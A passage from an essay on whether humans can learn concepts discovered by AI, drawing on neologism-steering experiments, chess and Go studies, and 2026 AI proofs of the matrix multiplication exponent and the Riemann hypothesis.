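Schut and colleagues taught with puzzles partly to avoid describing the concepts. They suspect a truly new concept may need a new word, because any description in existing words will make it sound like something familiar. Hewitt and colleagues make the same argument about language models. They suggest that researchers who find a direction resembling "sentiment" call it something like "sentiment_M", as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in ways nobody has worked out yet. People can also combine a new word with other words, which they can't do with a direction in a network.

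A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), tested whether new words can control a language model's answers. The researchers added a made-up word to a model's vocabulary and trained the model on examples of answers the word should produce, such as one-sentence answers. Training changed only the numbers that represent the new word. Including the word in a request then gave strong control over the answers. This worked for seven simple concepts and for some more complex ones from an existing test set.

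The researchers also asked the model what the new word meant. To test its description, they used it in place of the word in a request and checked whether the answers had the same property. The answers often did, but not always.

In one case, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word it had learned from single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" did make the model's answers much shorter, according to *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), which calls such words "machine-only synonyms". An English speaker would not guess this effect from the word's ordinary meaning.

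These experiments show that a model can learn a word for a concept and that people can use the word to control the model. But in each case the model did the learning, and people already have concepts like "short answers". To show that new words help people learn, researchers would have to teach people a word for an unfamiliar machine concept, then test whether they identify new cases better than people who studied the same examples without the word. Until someone does this, it makes sense to treat a new word mainly as a better way to refer to a concept.

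The example of "lack" also shows a risk in asking a model to explain its own concepts. The answer was accurate in that it had the right effect on the model, but people could learn almost nothing from it. A supervisor who relied on such explanations would need to test them on people as well as on the model.

### Why games are a favourable case

Chess and Go make learning from a machine unusually easy. The person and the machine both have access to the whole board, represented by the same pieces or stones. The rules are complete, and nothing outside the board can affect the result. An AI that plans in the wider world may use millions of measurements that its supervisor never sees, and may group them in ways no person would.

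Success in a game also means nearly the same thing for human players and programs. The small difference is that people sometimes choose moves that exploit an opponent's tiredness or lack of time, which was not a factor in AlphaZero's training. If people and an AI disagreed about a plan that affects people's lives, much of the disagreement could be about what makes an outcome good, and no number of worked examples from the AI would settle that.

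Centuries of play have also given people many chess and Go concepts to build on. The grandmaster in the bishop puzzle already knew what a weakened king was and only had to learn that it could be worth a queen. In a field where an AI was far ahead of people, they might have no existing concept so close to the new one.

These results support a modest version of claim 1c. People can learn at least some of the concepts that a very different learner found in the same world, including a few that human players had missed. The evidence that people can learn all of them is much weaker, because the chess study selected concepts that were easy to teach and the Go studies measured the quality of players' moves, not whether they had learned concepts.

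In games, people can also check what they have learned. The chess study counted a grandmaster's answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This standard is fair because anyone who doubts the move can play the position out and see who wins. Outside games, a supervisor often can't test an AI's plan before approving it. If the same AI also teaches the supervisor, a supervisor who comes to agree with it may only have learned its mistakes.

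## Whether mathematicians can learn from the AI proofs of 2026

Mathematics is less confined than chess or Go because someone who is stuck can invent new objects and definitions. In 2026, AI systems solved many problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so researchers can now ask whether the solutions contain ideas that people can learn. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, counts 722 manuscripts, covering 372 groups of related problems, in one OpenAI release on 6 October.

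A person can know that a proof is correct, follow its steps, or gain an idea from it to use elsewhere. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n². Someone can accept this because a computer has checked a proof. They can follow the main step, which is that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)². Or they can notice that every odd number is the difference between two neighbouring squares, so everything in the sum cancels except the last square. Someone who has that idea can apply it to cubes and see why 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 4³. Only the idea is teachable in the sense used here, because it carries over to new cases.

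### What a proof checker establishes

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. Each step of a proof must follow by a fixed rule from definitions, axioms or earlier results, and a small program called the kernel checks the steps one at a time. The kernel doesn't use the reasons for choosing those steps, and the person running it doesn't need to know them.

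People have to make sure that Lean has checked the right thing. For the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks.

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people confirmed this.
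3. The code proves that exact statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers besides Lean's own kernel accepted it, which guards against a bug in Lean.

The communities finished all this within a day. None of the checks required anyone to follow the argument, and the statement leaves explaining the new ideas to future work.

The proof that Lean checks may not be the one that people read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so a successful Lean check does not guarantee that the written proof is right.

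The length of a Lean proof is also a poor guide to how hard its ideas are. Anthropic reports that its AI model Claude used 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, although mathematicians had understood a proof of it since the 1990s.

### Faster matrix multiplication

The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, which reduces the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 for large matrices. The lowest exponent that any method can approach is called ω. By 2026, researchers had shown that ω is below 2.3712. OpenAI's October release lowered this upper bound to 9/4, or 2.25, and in November OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4.

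Outside researchers have explained the October result in detail. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, traces the main idea to an obstacle Strassen met in 1987. He was studying a calculation that uses few multiplications and is made up of small matrix products. These products don't fit together into a large one because one label counts rows in some of them and columns in others. Strassen threw away enough of them to stop the rest from overlapping, and researchers refined this approach for more than three decades.

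Li extracts a lemma from OpenAI's proofs that makes it possible to join the pieces after all. The lemma adds some polynomial multiplications, which take little computation, to keep the pieces separate, and reuses them over such a large problem that they add a negligible amount to the total work. Applied to Strassen's calculation from 1987, it lowers his limit from 2.479 to 2.322, which is below any limit people had proved in between.

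*Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the rest of the proof to facts about a function P(*a*, *b*). Roughly, P(*a*, *b*) is the size of the largest matrix multiplication that one can extract from multiplying a polynomial with *a* coefficients by one with *b* coefficients. The size of a matrix multiplication is the product of its three dimensions, which is *n*³ for two *n*-by-*n* matrices. For large *a*, the argument goes as follows.

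1. P(a, b) equals P(b, a), and each increase in b adds no more to P than the one before.
2. P(a, 4a − 1) is at least three times P(a, a). Increasing b by about 300 percent therefore raises P by at least 200 percent.
3. Since the earliest increases add the most, raising b by 1 percent from a must raise P by at least about 2/3 of a percent. By symmetry, the same is true of the other polynomial. Raising both by 1 percent adds at least about 4/3 of a percent, so P(a, a) grows at least as fast as a^(4/3).
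4. Multiplying two polynomials with a coefficients each takes only 2a − 1 multiplications. With r multiplications, one can multiply matrices with about r^(1/ω) rows, which is a size of r^(3/ω). So P(a, a) can't grow faster than a^(3/ω).
5. Both can be true only if 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, which means ω ≤ 9/4.

A reader still has to trust the first two facts or look up their proofs, but the explanation for 9/4 fits on half a page.

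OpenAI's proof shows that fast methods exist but doesn't construct one. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), Rafael Pass constructs one using the same kind of cancellation as in the sum of odd numbers. To multiply a polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, Pass multiplies A by the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, where z is the polynomials' variable. Multiplying the results by suitable powers of z and adding them cancels everything except the products of A with the first and last polynomials. These two products are far enough apart in powers of z to be read separately, and the other products follow from them one by one. The gap between the two has room for part of another product.

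In this way, c multiplications give c + 2 results, though the polynomials become slightly longer and the method introduces an error that a standard technique removes. OpenAI's proof contained the case c = 1, and Pass generalised it. The method would be useless in practice because it saves time only on unimaginably large matrices.

By the end of November, at least nine outside papers had simplified or extended the result. Some replaced OpenAI's more abstract tools with ones that specialists had used since 1990. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) extended the proof to other number systems and to matrices that aren't square. They also proved that no combination of the proof's ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4.

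Li used the lemma to settle a different question. In 2013 Cohn and Umans defined a looser form of matrix multiplication, in which each term may have its own non-zero coefficient, but they showed only that its exponent is related to ω. Li proved in about a page that the two exponents are equal. This is the clearest sign so far that people have learned an idea from an AI proof, because Li applied the idea to a case that the original proof did not cover.

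But experts who learned how the method works still did not know how far it could go. Writing before OpenAI's November result, Li knew of no obstacle to reaching an exponent of 2 with the same family of polynomial multiplications. Amanov and colleagues had ruled this out only for the ingredients used in the October proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below a given size can be from a simple estimate. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, released a proof of the hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean code with a four-page announcement. According to Torres, Alpöge left out a written proof because versions of it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Some of that length is padding. Alpöge mentions one version in which the first theorem begins with the observation that a number other than one half is either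 greater or less than one half. He acknowledges that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis is usually stated as the claim that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. Readers quickly outlined the proof in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, which divides it into 14 components and three main steps.

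1. Show that certain sums over the primes stay below a limit throughout long ranges of numbers, and that such ranges occur however far one goes.
2. Show that a zero to the right of the line would push the sums over that limit.
3. Use a symmetry that pairs zeros on the left with zeros on the right to rule out both.

The outline describes the last two steps as well understood. The difficulty is in the first step, which applies an established operation called a "theta lift" many times in a row. Each lift turns one highly symmetric function into another. Sums over numbers up to x require about √x lifts, so sums up to a million require about a thousand.

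Knowing this outline falls far short of following the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has led work on formal proofs, as saying "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Pagel writes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) that no human has read the 17 million lines. She expects them to contain new links between areas of mathematics, but thinks nobody knows where these links are or what they look like. The outline at least narrows the search by identifying the hardest part of the argument.

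Experts can also start from a familiar argument. Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of the one Sergei Stepanov used to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis in another number system. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture hall to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne discuss the new proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

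An earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis failed but led Claude to a smaller result, which it wrote up as a paper. Anthropic reports that Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then studied the work to see what was new and how it related to earlier research.

### New ideas and new combinations

Xie had an AI read the manuscripts on 38 of the most prominent groups of problems in OpenAI's release, looking for techniques that mathematicians might reuse. The AI classed some as new, including one in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. The proofs often applied established methods in new settings, as when one used a 2009 theorem about simple computing circuits to address a question in number theory. Xie found several new techniques but no new theory on the scale of the largest ones people have built.

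At least one of the devices, a lemma, has proved useful elsewhere. OpenAI used it to show that three-layer circuits need many components to solve a certain problem. Xie reports combining the lemma with known techniques to get a similar result for any fixed number of layers. The judgements of novelty are provisional, because they come mostly from an AI's reading and an incomplete search of earlier work.

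If most of the proofs recombine known tools, they should be easier to teach, because specialists already know the parts. The grandmasters mostly knew the parts of AlphaZero's chess concepts too. But knowing each part separately may not be enough when a proof has very many of them. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio sees the Riemann proof as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and few people can know all of that well.

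Because the proofs recombine existing ideas, they are also weaker evidence about whether people can learn alien concepts. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), the mathematician David Bessis says that the hard part of one of his best theorems was finding the right definitions, and that the proof was easy once he had them. An AI that invented equally fruitful definitions would be a better test of whether people can learn its concepts than one that found a surprising use for existing definitions.

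### Whether the proofs bring insight

Much of the debate goes back to the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (Ng, 2026) quotes Thurston's 1994 essay on the subject, which discusses the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Its first proof, in 1976, relied on a huge computer calculation. Thurston thought the proof was controversial mainly because people still wanted to understand it, not because they doubted it.

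De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand. They say a proof normally lets a mathematician check a result without taking anyone's word for it, but the AI proofs offer people no such insight. Their criticism fits the Riemann proof as it stood in November, but it is wrong about matrix multiplication, where people can check the argument for themselves. Pagel similarly describes OpenAI's results as mostly unintelligible to humans. That may be true of most of them, but evidently not all of them stayed unintelligible.

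Najib Idrissi takes a middle position in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026). He thinks that knowing a statement is true has value even if the proof explains nothing, but that the work isn't finished until somebody understands why it is true. The mathematician Terence Tao has similarly argued that people in his field should get less credit for proving something first and more for digesting proofs. According to McBurnett, Tao particularly values the stage when a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". Matrix multiplication went through much of this process in about a month, but Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years for the Riemann hypothesis.

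AI may speed this up, but the evidence is mixed. Idrissi uses language models to explain unfamiliar mathematics, but finds that they write paragraphs about elementary details and mention the key point only in passing. They seem to be better at finding mistakes. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, a colleague posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. A human expert had been reading the proof for months. Within about eight hours of its posting, people using several AI models reported problems in it.

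Stan Letovsky, who studied how programmers understand code, suggests in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) that an obscure proof may have an equivalent that is clear to people. He proposes searching for it by compression. A program could look for patterns that recur in the proof, name each one, and replace every occurrence with its name. This fits Feldman's results on the length of rules, and some of the named patterns might be concepts worth teaching.

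Mathematicians may not always be able to compress a proof enough to understand it. Logicians have known since Kurt Gödel's work in the 1930s that some short theorems have no short proof in a given formal system. Decades after the four-colour theorem was first proved, mathematicians had found simpler proofs, but these still needed a computer to work through hundreds of cases. So a proof can remain hard to explain for a long time, though someone may eventually find a better one.

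The Riemann proof has not yet been explained, but it may still be explainable. Its authors released it before trying to make it readable, and Alpöge expects much shorter arguments to follow. Showing that it is unexplainable would require a reason why no short version exists, and nobody has offered one. Years of failed attempts by experts with AI help would be weaker evidence.

### What the proofs can show about natural abstractions

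The natural abstraction hypothesis applies to mathematics only by extension, because noise and distance wipe out the details of physical systems but not those of mathematical objects. Different minds may still find the same compact mathematical ideas useful, but arguments from chaos and redundancy give no reason to expect this.

The models also learned from human mathematics. They probably use polynomial multiplication and theta lifts partly because people wrote about them, which makes their proofs easier to learn from than those of a system that had developed mathematics on its own, the way AlphaZero learned chess.

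Matrix multiplication may be an unusually easy case too. The problem was famous, its specialists had known the main obstacle since 1990, and the solution was short. Results that nobody could simplify would not have led to so many papers so quickly, a selection effect similar to that of the teachability filter in the chess study. Some of the outside authors may also have used AI to understand the proof, so the speed of their work doesn't show how quickly people learn unaided.

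A fairer test would start with a random sample of the AI proofs, including obscure ones. Mathematicians would study each proof for a fixed time and then try to solve new problems that depend on its main idea. A comparison group would try the same problems after studying only the older literature. Nobody has published such a study.
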